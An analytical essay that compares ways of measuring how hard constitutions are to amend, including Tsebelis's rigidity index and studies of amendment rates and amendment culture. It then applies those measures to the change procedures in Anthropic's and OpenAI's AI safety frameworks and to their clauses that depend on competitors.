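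Alternative procedures are a more serious problem. Tsebelis scores the procedure that comes first in the constitution, on the ground that its founders meant it to be the main one, and subtracts 0.01 for each of the others, one-fiftieth of the weight given to a referendum. But an extra procedure can in theory open the whole constitution to change. Chile's constitution had three procedures, and by Tsebelis's own analysis, any arrangement could be changed by at least one of them. The core was therefore empty, as it is in Britain, where a simple majority in parliament is enough. Yet Chile scores 1.19 and Britain 0.5.

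Choosing the route with the lowest score, as Pew does, would not solve this. Italy's constitution allows an amendment either by simple majorities in both chambers and a referendum, which gives Italy its score of 1.095, or by two-thirds majorities in both chambers without a referendum, which would score about 0.78. In 2016 Prime Minister Matteo Renzi wanted to reduce the Senate's powers. He chose the referendum because two-thirds of the senators would never have voted for the plan, but the voters rejected it. The route with the higher score was easier to attempt for that amendment, but recognizing this requires knowing what the senators wanted.

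The 0.01 adjustments give equal weight to such different provisions as a delay of several months and a quorum, although a delay gives opponents time to organise and a quorum may never matter. Some of these provisions can also raise the effective majority. Tsebelis himself showed in 2000 that if a third of the members are absent, a rule requiring a majority of all members requires three-quarters of those who vote. Germany's two-thirds of all members becomes 74 percent of those present if one member in ten is absent. Denmark's rule that the yes votes in the referendum must amount to 40 percent of the electorate adds 0.01 to the score, but at a turnout of 60 percent it requires the approval of two-thirds of those voting.

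Some evidence supports giving repeated votes little weight. Dixon and Holden found that American states whose legislatures must pass an amendment in two successive sessions did not amend their constitutions significantly less often than the others.

Deciding what counts as minor also takes judgment. Australia and Switzerland both require a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in most of the states or cantons. Tsebelis scores the regional requirement 0.01 in Australia and 0.5 in Switzerland. Scoring Australia like Switzerland would raise its total from 1.093 to about 1.58, the highest in the index, while scoring Switzerland like Australia would lower its total to 0.50, level with New Zealand's.

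Adding thresholds also gives the number of bodies more weight than the size of the majority. A unanimous vote in a single chamber would score 1.00, the same as a simple majority there followed by a referendum, though few politicians would think the two equally difficult. Bulgaria and Mongolia, which require three-quarters of a single chamber, score 0.77 and 0.76, while Iceland, which requires simple majorities before and after an election, scores just over 1.

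### The same fraction in bodies of different sizes

A two-thirds requirement in one chamber contributes 0.667 to the index whether the chamber has fourteen members or several hundred. But the same fraction is not equally hard to reach in bodies of different sizes, which Dixon and Holden call the "denominator problem". As their coin tosses illustrate, a large body is less likely to reach two-thirds by chance. A body's size can also affect its core. A small group drawn from a divided country may happen to agree and so have a small core, while a large group will probably reproduce the country's divisions and have a larger one.

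Dixon and Holden also consider a bargaining explanation, which they take from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's work on collective decisions. In a larger body, more people have to be heard and persuaded, and members who are unsure what the others will do are slower to concede.

To see whether size matters in practice, Dixon and Holden collected yearly records for 41 American states, more than 4,300 observations. An increase of about 73 members in the lower house (one standard deviation) went with 0.27 fewer amendments a year, which they put at 14.6 percent of the average. The true drop may be larger, about 23 percent, because coefficients in the type of model they used normally describe changes in the logarithm of the expected number of amendments.

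The details fit the chance explanation better than the bargaining explanation. Having to pass an amendment twice should make bargaining harder, but it had no clear effect. Size also made little difference in states where a simple majority of the legislature is enough. This is what we would expect if votes were coin tosses, because the probability of a simple majority would stay close to one-half however many people voted.

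The size of each state's lower house did not vary over time in the data, so the result rests on comparisons between states that differ in many other ways. When Dixon and Holden used one overall amendment rate for each state instead of yearly records, the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

They suggest that drafters could let the required majority fall as a legislature grows. An index could make a similar correction by giving the same fraction fewer points in a smaller body, but rounding would make the correction irregular in very small bodies. A two-thirds rule requires four votes in a body of five, which members voting by coin toss would reach 19 percent of the time. It also requires four votes in a body of six, where the chance rises to 34 percent. With seven members it requires five votes, and the chance drops to 23 percent. National legislatures are rarely this small, but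 company boards often are.

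## Amendment rates, and whether harder procedures lower them

If rigidity scores measure how hard constitutions are to amend, countries with higher scores should amend theirs less often. Political scientists have tested this prediction since 1994 and still disagree about the result, partly because they count amendments differently.

### Counting amendments

The most direct way to calculate an amendment rate is to divide the number of amendments by the constitution's age in years. *Amending the Constitution* (Dinan 2019) uses this method and reports a rate of 1.7 amendments a year for Missouri's constitution, in force since 1945. Alabama had the highest rate of any American state, at about eight a year.

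Tsebelis instead counts the years in which at least one amendment passed and divides them by the total number of years. This rate can't exceed 1, so Alabama could score no higher than a state that passed one amendment every year. The first ten amendments to the United States Constitution, which took effect together in 1791, count as ten amendments by the first method and as one year by Tsebelis's. Tsebelis prefers to count years because countries usually vote on all of a year's amendments in the same procedure.

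Neither method records how much of the text changed. If one parliament rewrote thirty articles in a single vote and another made the same changes one at a time over thirty years, the second country would have thirty times the amendment rate of the first.

When a country or state replaces its constitution, the count of its amendments starts again. Alabama's current constitution took effect in January 2023, and Wake Forest University's *Amendments and Length of State Constitutions* (2024) lists 18 amendments to it. That count leaves out the 900 or so amendments to the previous constitution, which dated from 1901. Replacement is common elsewhere too. In an interview with Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*, Albert said that constitutions last about 19 years on average worldwide and 43 in democracies. A country that wrote a new constitution every twenty years and never amended one would have an amendment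 rate of zero.

A constitution's length matters as well, because a detailed text contains more that can go out of date. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* reports lengths from 165 words, in a 1907 document from Bhutan, to 115,325, in India's constitution as amended to 2002. Researchers often adjust for length, but amendments usually add words, so a long text may be a result of frequent amendment as well as a cause. Dixon and Holden had only the current length of each American state constitution and used it for every earlier year, so words added in the 1990s could help to predict amendments made in the 1890s.

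Because Tsebelis studies only democracies, he leaves out the years in which a country scored below a cutoff on the Polity index, which rates how democratic governments are. Suppose a constitution is forty years old and the country spent ten of those years under a dictator. Amendments passed in nine years, six of them during the dictatorship. The amendment rate is 9/40, or 0.225, for the whole period, but 3/30, or 0.10, for the democratic years. Tsebelis also leaves out the earlier history of Britain, Turkey and Taiwan because they had changed their amendment rules.

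A count of successful amendments also leaves out proposals that failed. According to Wake Forest University's table, which includes both, Californians have adopted 542 of the 920 amendments put to them since 1879, or 3.7 a year, and Alaskans have adopted 29 of 43 since 1959, or 0.4 a year. But Alaskans approved a larger share of proposals, 67 percent compared with 59 percent in California. California amends more often because its voters see about six proposals a year, while Alaska's see about two every three years.

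### Grading amendments by importance

Counting trivial amendments together with important ones could hide an effect of rigidity on the important ones. Tsebelis cites research on the United States Congress which found that divided party control reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent, made no real difference to the number of moderately important laws, and was associated with an increase in trivial ones. A count of all laws would have hidden these differences.

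To separate amendments in the same way, Tsebelis asked specialists on each country to sort them into three classes:

- Class 3 is for amendments of exceptional significance, which transformed the understanding of at least one area of the constitution. An amendment that introduces an entirely new class of individual rights belongs here.
- Class 2 is for significant amendments, which change an important feature without transforming it, for example by altering a power of the legislature or extending the vote to more people.
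- Class 1 is for all the others, which are the majority.

Tsebelis posted the survey on a constitutional law blog and also wrote to experts directly. Countries with any responses had between one and six, and he graded the rest himself. Where the experts disagreed, he took the median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the median fell between them. The experts rarely disputed the underlying record, rejecting 14 of 866 amendments as never having happened and pointing out one that was missing.

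The grades are less certain than the count. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* that an amendment's importance depends on the political context that produced it. This is a good reason to have country specialists grade amendments, but different specialists graded different countries, so a class 2 amendment in Norway may not be comparable with one in Brazil. The top class also includes every amendment that a country's highest court later struck down because of its content, so some of the changes graded as most transformative may have had no lasting legal effect.

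### From Lutz to amendment culture

The American states are useful for studying amendment rates because they amend their constitutions so often. The Brennan Center's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States* counts around 7,000 amendments to the current state constitutions, compared with 27 to the federal one. Lutz found that amendment rates were lower where the procedure was harder and higher where the text was longer, both in the states and across countries. An equation using both factors predicted rates close to the actual ones.

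Later studies often failed to confirm the first pattern. Lorenz, Rasch and Congleton, and the political scientist John Ferejohn all found little or no relationship between rigidity and amendment rates across countries. Dixon and Holden credit Ferejohn with showing that the choice of data can change the conclusion. Lutz had used one overall rate for each constitution, which hides any change in the rules or the rate during the constitution's lifetime.

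The largest study, Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, examined 790 current and former constitutions. It tested several features of the amendment procedure, including the size of the majority, the number of bodies that must approve, and whether the legislature must vote in more than one session. None had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance. Some estimates were even the opposite of what would be expected, with larger majorities and repeated votes associated with more amendments.

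Ginsburg and Melton proposed that *amendment culture* matters more than procedure. They define it as a society's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, regardless of the particular issue or the pressure for change. They compare it to viscosity because, under identical rules, amendments pass more slowly where people are more reluctant to change the constitution at all.

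Britain is the clearest example of reluctance without a procedural barrier, since Parliament can change any constitutional rule by a simple majority, but Contiades and Fotiadou argue that politicians restrain themselves in constitutional matters. In Greece, a general election must take place between the two parliamentary votes on an amendment. The rule's designers wanted the election to give the people a say, but Greeks seldom think about amendments when they vote, and Contiades and Fotiadou consider distrust between the parties a greater obstacle to amendment than the election requirement.

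No survey had measured attitudes to amendment across countries, so Ginsburg and Melton estimated them from the amendment rate of each country's previous constitution. They took frequent amendment as a sign of a permissive culture that probably continued under the new constitution. This measure predicted the current constitution's amendment rate better than any feature of the amendment procedure did.

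But the previous rate is a good measure of attitudes only if procedure had little effect on it, which is the question at issue. For example, *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the Articles of Confederation, which the US Constitution replaced, were never amended. Amending them required the consent of all thirteen states, so their rate of zero may reflect the procedure more than Americans' attitudes toward amendment.

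The previous rate also reflects more than attitudes. Ginsburg and Melton themselves point out that two countries with the same procedure can have different amendment rates because one has a dominant party that wants changes and the other has many small parties that oppose them. If the party system outlasts the constitution, it will affect the rate under both the old constitution and the new one, even if people in the two countries have the same attitude to amendment.

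### Why the previous rate can hide the effect of procedure

Tsebelis objects that the previous constitution's amendment rate is a *lagged dependent variable*, an earlier value of the thing to be explained. Including one in a regression can make other causes look unimportant. Suppose that for a century a country has required referendums on constitutional amendments, retaining the rule when it replaced its constitution, and that the rule has kept the amendment rate low throughout. The low rate under the old constitution will predict the low rate under the new one very well, so the referendum rule will add little to the prediction. A researcher might then conclude that the rule has no effect and that culture explains everything.

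This can happen only if amendment procedures persist from one constitution to the next. Tsebelis later checked the democracies in his data and found that they usually do. Most countries that replaced their constitution while they were democratic kept the same rigidity score, and so did a majority even of those that moved from dictatorship to democracy. To separate the effects of culture and procedure, a researcher would need many countries that changed their procedure while attitudes stayed the same, and there are few.

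Tsebelis also tested the objection on artificial data. He generated amendment rates from a formula in which the previous rate and three features of the procedure all had known effects, then ran a regression like Ginsburg and Melton's. With 100 simulated cases, it gave these estimates:

| Cause | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous amendment rate | 0.8 | 0.975 |
| Procedural feature A | 0.1 | −0.584 |
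| Procedural feature B | 0.8 | 0.102 |
| Procedural feature C | 0.3 | −0.013 |

The regression overstated the effect of the previous rate and missed the effects of all three procedural features, two of which had the wrong sign. Only the previous rate was statistically significant. A regression of this kind can therefore miss a real effect of procedure, which casts doubt on the finding that procedure doesn't matter. The simulation doesn't show that culture is irrelevant, though, because Tsebelis gave the previous rate a large effect.

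A more direct measure of attitudes would avoid the problem. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) used cultural indices that the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from surveys. The study covered up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. Amendment rates were higher in more individualistic societies and lower in those where people are less comfortable with uncertainty. Once Tarabar and Young accounted for these traits, the previous constitution's amendment rate no longer reliably predicted the current one's.

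This result supports the idea that culture matters but weakens the case for Ginsburg and Melton's way of measuring it. The indices began with Hofstede's surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, who may not have been typical of their countries, and none of the questions concerned constitutions. Tsebelis adds that if individualism shaped policy so directly, individualistic countries should have lower income taxes, but in the 28 democracies he checked, they had higher ones. The example is a little unfair, since people may have many reasons to accept taxes, but it shows how indirect the link is between a general trait and an amendment.

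### Rigidity and amendment rates in 94 democracies

Tsebelis then compared amendment rates with his own rigidity index. The 94 democracies he studied amended their constitutions in an average of 28 percent of their democratic years. The standardised coefficient for rigidity was −0.335, so a constitution one standard deviation more rigid than another had, on average, an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower. If rigidity and amendment rates were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand.

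The difference is just over 0.06 amendment years per year. A referendum requirement adds nearly two standard deviations of rigidity, which would correspond to a fall in the amendment rate from 0.28 to about 0.17, or from more than one year in four to about one in six. Because this compares different countries, a country that introduced a referendum might not see the same drop.

On its own, a country's rigidity score is also a poor predictor of how often it amends its constitution. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the square of the standardised coefficient is the share of the variance that the variable explains. For Tsebelis's coefficient, that is 0.335², or about 11 percent. Some of the remaining 89 percent may come from errors in the index, such as the small adjustments it makes for alternative procedures.

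Tsebelis expects amendment rates to vary widely among flexible constitutions and to be uniformly low among rigid ones, because in his theory a rigid constitution prevents amendments while a flexible one only permits them. Rigidity is therefore sufficient for a low rate, but not necessary. A graph of countries' amendment rates against the rigidity of their constitutions should be shaped like a funnel, narrowing as rigidity increases.

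```
Amendment
  rate
   |  *
   |  *   *
   |  *  *    *
   |    *   *    *
   |  *   *   *    *   *
   |  *  *   *   *   *   *   *
   +------------------------------
     flexible             rigid
```

Tsebelis used a *heteroskedastic* regression, which estimates how both the average and the spread change as rigidity increases. An ordinary regression assumes that the spread stays about the same. He compared his model with one in which rigidity affected only the average and one in which it had no effect. He made this comparison for all amendments, for classes 2 and 3 together, and for class 3 alone.

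As Tsebelis had predicted, both the average amendment rate and its spread declined with rigidity. He compared a heteroskedastic model, which lets the spread vary with rigidity as well as the average, with one in which rigidity had no effect. The probability of so large an improvement in fit by chance was 0.008 for all amendments and below 0.001 for the two groups of more important amendments. Tsebelis concludes that the relationship is stronger for important amendments, but these probabilities measure the strength of the evidence against no relationship, not the size of the effect. The improvement came mostly from the falling average for all amendments and mainly from the narrowing spread for the important ones.

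Some narrowing would occur anyway, because an amendment rate can't fall below zero. If a country has a 28 percent chance of an amendment each year, its rate over 25 years will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.28 × 0.72 / 25), or about 0.09. If the chance is only 5 percent, the standard deviation is about 0.04. The rates of rigid countries would therefore lie closer together simply because they are low. Dixon and Holden warn of a related problem in their state data, where an ordinary regression may predict a negative number of amendments, so they used a model designed for counts. The funnel fits Tsebelis's theory, but a heteroskedastic regression alone can't show how much of it comes from politicians choosing not to amend flexible constitutions.

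Differences in the samples may also explain why Tsebelis found an effect where Ginsburg and Melton didn't. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where the written procedure may not constrain anyone. For democracies, the evidence now favours the view that harder procedures modestly lower amendment rates.

### Social capital, and the contrast between India and Spain

If flexible constitutions permit amendments but don't cause them, something else must explain why some countries make so many. A 2023 study in the *American Political Science Review* tested one possible explanation, social capital, which means people's trust in institutions and their participation in civic life. The researchers reasoned that where citizens join groups and trust politicians, social movements can more easily gather support for an amendment, and rival parties can more easily strike the deals that a demanding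 procedure requires.

The study began with 57 democracies covered by the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and measured rigidity with Tsebelis's index. More rigid constitutions had fewer amendments, even after adjusting for the length of the text. Countries had more amendments where political trust was higher, or where more people signed petitions, joined boycotts and protested. Membership of voluntary groups made no clear difference. The study accepted effects at a probability of 90 percent, which is more lenient than the usual 95.

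India and Spain illustrate the result. Their constitutions are about equally flexible on Tsebelis's index, but India's amendment rate is more than ten times Spain's. Indians have amended their constitution over a hundred times since 1950. The two countries' positions among the 54 to 59 countries ranked on each measure of social capital are very different:

| | India | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity, percentile | 10th | 13th |
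| Confidence in government | 22nd | 55th |
| Confidence in courts | 20th | 44th |
| Confidence in political parties | 15th | 46th |
| Membership of groups | among the top 10 | 35th |
| Attending demonstrations | 11th | 2nd |

The comparison shows that countries with low rigidity scores can have very different amendment rates. It is much weaker evidence that trust explains the difference, because India and Spain differ in many other ways. India's constitution, for example, is among the longest in the world and contains many details that politicians may want to update. The study's statistical analysis adjusted for length, which isn't possible when comparing only two countries.

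Following the same countries over time gives better evidence, because features that don't change can't explain why amendments become more or less frequent. The researchers did this for 80 democracies, using yearly ratings of how active civil society was. When the ratings rose, amendments became more likely in every country except South Korea and Denmark. The increase was large in India and small in the United States and Japan. Rigidity varied over time in only 16 countries, as the party makeup of their two chambers diverged or converged. In those countries, amendments were less likely when the chambers differed more.

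In the American states, requiring a two-thirds vote in the legislature instead of a simple majority made no reliable difference to how many amendments it proposed, but differences in referendum rules did affect how many the voters ratified. An index that adds both requirements into one score would not show this difference.

Tsebelis accepts that comparing a country with itself over time is productive, but doubts comparisons between countries. Among the many indicators of social capital, he found that signing petitions had the strongest positive correlation with amendment rates, while membership of groups and trade unions had a negative one, so the result depends on which indicators a researcher chooses. When he added his rigidity index to the analysis, most of the social-capital measures were no longer statistically significant.

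### Albert's case against ranking constitutions

The studies above all assume that amendment difficulty can be given a number. *Measuring Amendment Difficulty* (Albert 2019) concludes that rankings of it are "doomed to failure" and may not be worth the effort. Albert argues that they leave out anything that isn't in the text. Politicians sometimes change how an amendment procedure works without rewriting it, so someone who only reads the constitution can't see the real procedure. People may also revere a constitution too much to alter it, and difficulty can change over time while the rules stay the same.

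Delaney (2020), in *Constitutional Amendments from Design to Culture*, points out that the United States had another burst of amendments after the one early in the twentieth century. The country adopted four between 1960 and 1971, and Congress proposed a fifth, the Equal Rights Amendment, in 1972, but today the Constitution seems impossible to amend.

Albert also thinks a single measure of amendment culture is too simple. A culture may speed up formal amendment, or make it practically impossible even when the rules allow it. It may also redirect pressure for change to other channels, such as the courts. Two countries could therefore have equally low amendment rates, one because almost nothing changes and the other because judges make the changes instead.

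Tsebelis replies that unwritten influences make amendment harder in some countries and easier in others, and that nobody has found a rule for predicting which. He therefore treats them as random error, which tends to cancel out when there are enough countries. In one simulation, he made the unwritten influences vary two and a half times as much as the written rules and set the true effect of the written rules at −0.6. The estimated effect was −1.553 with ten countries, more than twice its true size, and −0.616 with 100.

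This is a good defence of studying the average effect of rigidity across many countries, but it does little to defend ranking individual countries, which is Albert's main target. In the simulation with 100 countries, the written rules explained only about 6 percent of the variation in amendment rates, so any one country's score would have been a very unreliable guide. Comparing AI safety frameworks would have the same problem, because there are only about a dozen of them and errors have little chance to cancel out.

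The reply also assumes that the unwritten influences are unrelated to the written rules, but Delaney suggests a possible connection. The first American Congress debated whether to insert amendments into the Constitution or add them at the end. Roger Sherman, a member, wanted to leave the original text intact because it was the act of the people, while amendments would be acts of the state governments. Delaney asks whether keeping the original text intact encouraged a culture of reluctance to amend it.

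If a hard procedure makes people revere a constitution, they will amend it less often, and a regression estimate of the procedure's effect should include this reduction. But drafters may also choose a hard procedure because their society already distrusts constitutional change. Such a society would rarely amend its constitution under any procedure, so the regression would overstate the procedure's effect.

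### Low rates and circular indices

A low amendment rate doesn't prove that a text is hard to change, because there may have been no demand for change. Ranking constitutions by amendment rate would make Spain's look far more rigid than India's, although Tsebelis's index puts them close together. Likewise, an AI company that has left its safety framework unchanged for a year may have been unable to change it, or may have had no reason to. Failed proposals can help distinguish these cases, since each one shows that somebody wanted a change and couldn't get it. But people seldom propose changes they expect to fail, so there may be demand for change even if no proposal has failed.

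The opposite mistake is to build the amendment rate into a rigidity index and then use the index to explain the rate. Suppose a procedure's difficulty, *P*, has no relationship at all with the amendment rate, *A*, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who believes that frequent amendment is a sign of flexibility defines rigidity as

*R* = *P* − *A*

The correlation between *R* and *A* would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. Rigidity would appear to explain half the variation in amendment rates, far more than the 11 percent in Tsebelis's data, even though the procedure has no effect on them.

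When Ginsburg and Melton later tested whether procedure matters, they didn't use the 2009 index they had built with Elkins, and Tsebelis suspects that circularity was the reason. Such an index can still help predict other outcomes. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that more flexible constitutions were generally less likely to be replaced, up to a score close to India's, beyond which the risk rose again. But drafters can learn little from this about which procedure to choose, because the score depends partly on social conditions that they can't write into a constitution.

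Tsebelis's earlier work avoids circularity by keeping the measures of procedure and amendment rate separate. He predicted each country's amendment rate from its procedure and studied the gap between the predicted and actual rates. Countries with longer constitutions amended them more often than predicted.

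## How AI developers may change their safety frameworks

A researcher can score the steps a safety framework requires for changes the same way as the steps a constitution requires for amendments. The main complication is that the bodies that amend a constitution usually answer to different voters, while the people who change a company's framework may owe their jobs to one another.

### The change clause in the RSP

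Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board of Directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. For recent versions, it has also posted a redline, a copy with the changes marked.

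The clause lacks many of the obstacles found in constitutions. It has no supermajority requirement, so a simple majority of directors is presumably enough. It sets no waiting period before the vote or between publishing a change and applying it, so the public may first see a new rule on the day it takes effect. Only the company's own executives and directors have to agree to a change.

The clause also has no special protection. It is one of the policy's listed governance measures, and the people who can change the rest of the policy can change it by the same steps. For example, the Board could consult the Trust about removing the duty to consult it, and then remove that duty.

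This makes the Trust's other powers under the policy weaker than they look. The Trust can veto a risk assessment that rests largely on a comparison with rival models, but it has no veto over changes to the policy. Executives who expected the Trust to reject an assessment could ask the Board to delete the requirement for the Trust's approval. Anthropic could likewise remove the Trust's power, added in April 2026, to demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

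### A score for the RSP

On Tsebelis's index, the Board's vote scores 0.5, the same as a simple majority in a parliament. Tsebelis does not score consultation, but it seems fair to treat it as a minor provision, which adds 0.01. The total of 0.51 is close to the bottom of the range for democracies.

However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each stop a change by refusing to propose it, so each arguably adds another 0.5 to the score, as an elected president does when their consent is required. The RSP would then tie with Denmark at the top of the index.

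| Who counts as a separate veto player | Calculation | Score | Closest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 0.5 + 0.01 | 0.51 | New Zealand (0.50) |
| Board and chief executive | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.01 | 1.01 | Switzerland (0.99) |
| Board, chief executive and officer | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.01 | 1.51 | Denmark (1.51) |

One sentence of the RSP can therefore yield almost any rigidity score that a democracy has received. The correct score depends on whether these people can disagree with one another and refuse to give in.

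Suppose the policy required thirty days of testing before a model's release. The chief executive would like twenty days, the Board's median director twenty-five, and the officer forty. If all three must agree to a change, the officer can block any cut, and no testing period from twenty to forty days can be changed. If the officer always goes along with the chief executive, only periods from twenty to twenty-five days are protected, so the chief executive and the Board can shorten the thirty-day test even though the clause has the same wording.

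The score also depends on the direction of the change. Outsiders worry most about a loosening that the chief executive wants. His consent is no obstacle to that because he proposes it himself, so the highest defensible score for such a change is 1.01, which requires the officer to be truly independent. His consent matters more if the directors want a stricter policy and he doesn't, because he can decline to propose it. The directors would then have to persuade him, replace him or ignore the clause.

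### Who appoints whom at Anthropic

The RSP describes the Responsible Scaling Officer as "a designated member of staff" but sets no fixed term and doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer is a weak veto player but still has some power. Anthropic promises in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, so an officer who resigned over a proposed change could explain why. Staff can also report suspected violations of the policy, and at least one Board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. These provisions make it more embarrassing to override an honest officer without adding a formal obstacle.

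The Board is more independent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists its seven seats as of early October, before the company offered shares to the public. Holders of common stock had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had a fourth seat to fill.

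The chief executive could break a tie, which mattered while one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. With six directors in place, the three elected by shareholders could outvote the Trust's three, because the chief executive would decide a three-to-three split. Filling the vacant seat could therefore allow the Trust's directors to block a change to the RSP, since the shareholders' directors would then need the support of one of the Trust's four. This assumes that the tie-breaking rule covers such votes.

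Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the voting structure after the offering. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the Board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent. They normally can't change the outcome of any vote, so buying shares gives an investor no control over the RSP. If the founders deadlock, however, the votes of their share are split in the same proportions as the public's.

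The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. Staggered terms would slow down anyone trying to change the policy by replacing the directors.

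Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the Trust to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, and that the Trust can remove directors as well as elect them. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that is right, the trustees might resist an obvious retreat but miss a technical change that weakened a threshold.

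The founders and employees may also be able to overrule the Trust by acting together, as Mowshowitz reads the registration statement. In the company's earlier certificate of incorporation, loops found no such power, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. loops inferred that any means of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement. That agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't work out how many people would have to cooperate to remove the Trust.

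The people at the top also have close ties to one another. Because the Trust controls the Board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the requirement to have an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The Board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust elected.

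On this evidence, the Board is a real veto player because most of its seats do not depend on the chief executive. The Trust's right to be consulted should probably count for more than 0.01, because a body that can dismiss a majority of the directors is hard to ignore. If the Trust counted as a full veto player, the score for a loosening that the chief executive wants would be about 1.0. The score is therefore better given as a range, from 0.51 to 1.0, than as a single number.

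Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can pursue the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, alongside stockholders' financial interests. This gives directors a legal defense if they keep a costly safety rule that investors want removed. But the same legal form gives them little reason to fear a lawsuit if they drop the rule, and they could defend either decision as good for humanity. Experts whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

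### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places the decision lower in the company. A Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
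| Who advises | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves | Board | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Role of the board | Must approve beforehand | May reverse the decision afterwards |
| Waiting period | None | None |
| Publication | By the effective date, with a change log | Not specified, though version 2 includes a change log |
| Consent from outside | None | None |
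| Regular review of the text | No fixed interval | At least once a year |

The advisory group is a clear example of an absorbed veto player. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, cannot "filibuster". A member who opposed a change could argue against it but could not stop it, and might not be reappointed.

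On Tsebelis's scale, one person's consent plus advice scores 0.51, the same as the lowest-scoring reading of the RSP. Despite the equal scores, Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what happens when directors do nothing. A change at Anthropic fails unless the Board votes for it, while a change at OpenAI stands unless the board intervenes. Directors who are busy, divided or badly informed will therefore tend to preserve the text at Anthropic and let it change at OpenAI. Tsebelis's index omits this difference because it counts only consent that a change needs in advance.

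The lack of a waiting period matters most when a rule is about to become burdensome. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level before the company has specified adequate safeguards for it. It also states that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. By then it had determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, confirmed the Critical rating.

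A rewrite at such a moment may well improve the rules, since OpenAI had just learned what a model at that level could do. But a company is under the greatest pressure to soften a rule when the rule is about to apply. A clause that delayed any loosening by six months, while letting stricter rules take effect at once, would partly separate these two motives, but neither company's clause does this.

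### Clauses that depend on competitors

A framework can also let a company lower its protections without changing a word. OpenAI's framework recognises that another developer might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may relax its own requirements in the same area, provided that it meets three conditions:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
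- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its protections stronger than its rival's, but the minimum then depends on the rival with the weakest protections. If protections could be rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless competitor at 3, the clause would allow OpenAI to drop to just above 3 if OpenAI itself judged that the competitor's model had already created most of the danger. In constitutional terms, this is an alternative procedure for relaxing a rule, and a score based only on the change clause would not account for it.

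Other developers have made similar reservations. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could move Meta's model below that level.

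Anthropic has had a clause of this kind from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original RSP of 2023 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor's work was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the United States government to regulate the risk.

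Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many readers thought its promise to pause was binding and the company did not correct them. The clause was in a footnote, so a person who scored only the main text would have made the same mistake.

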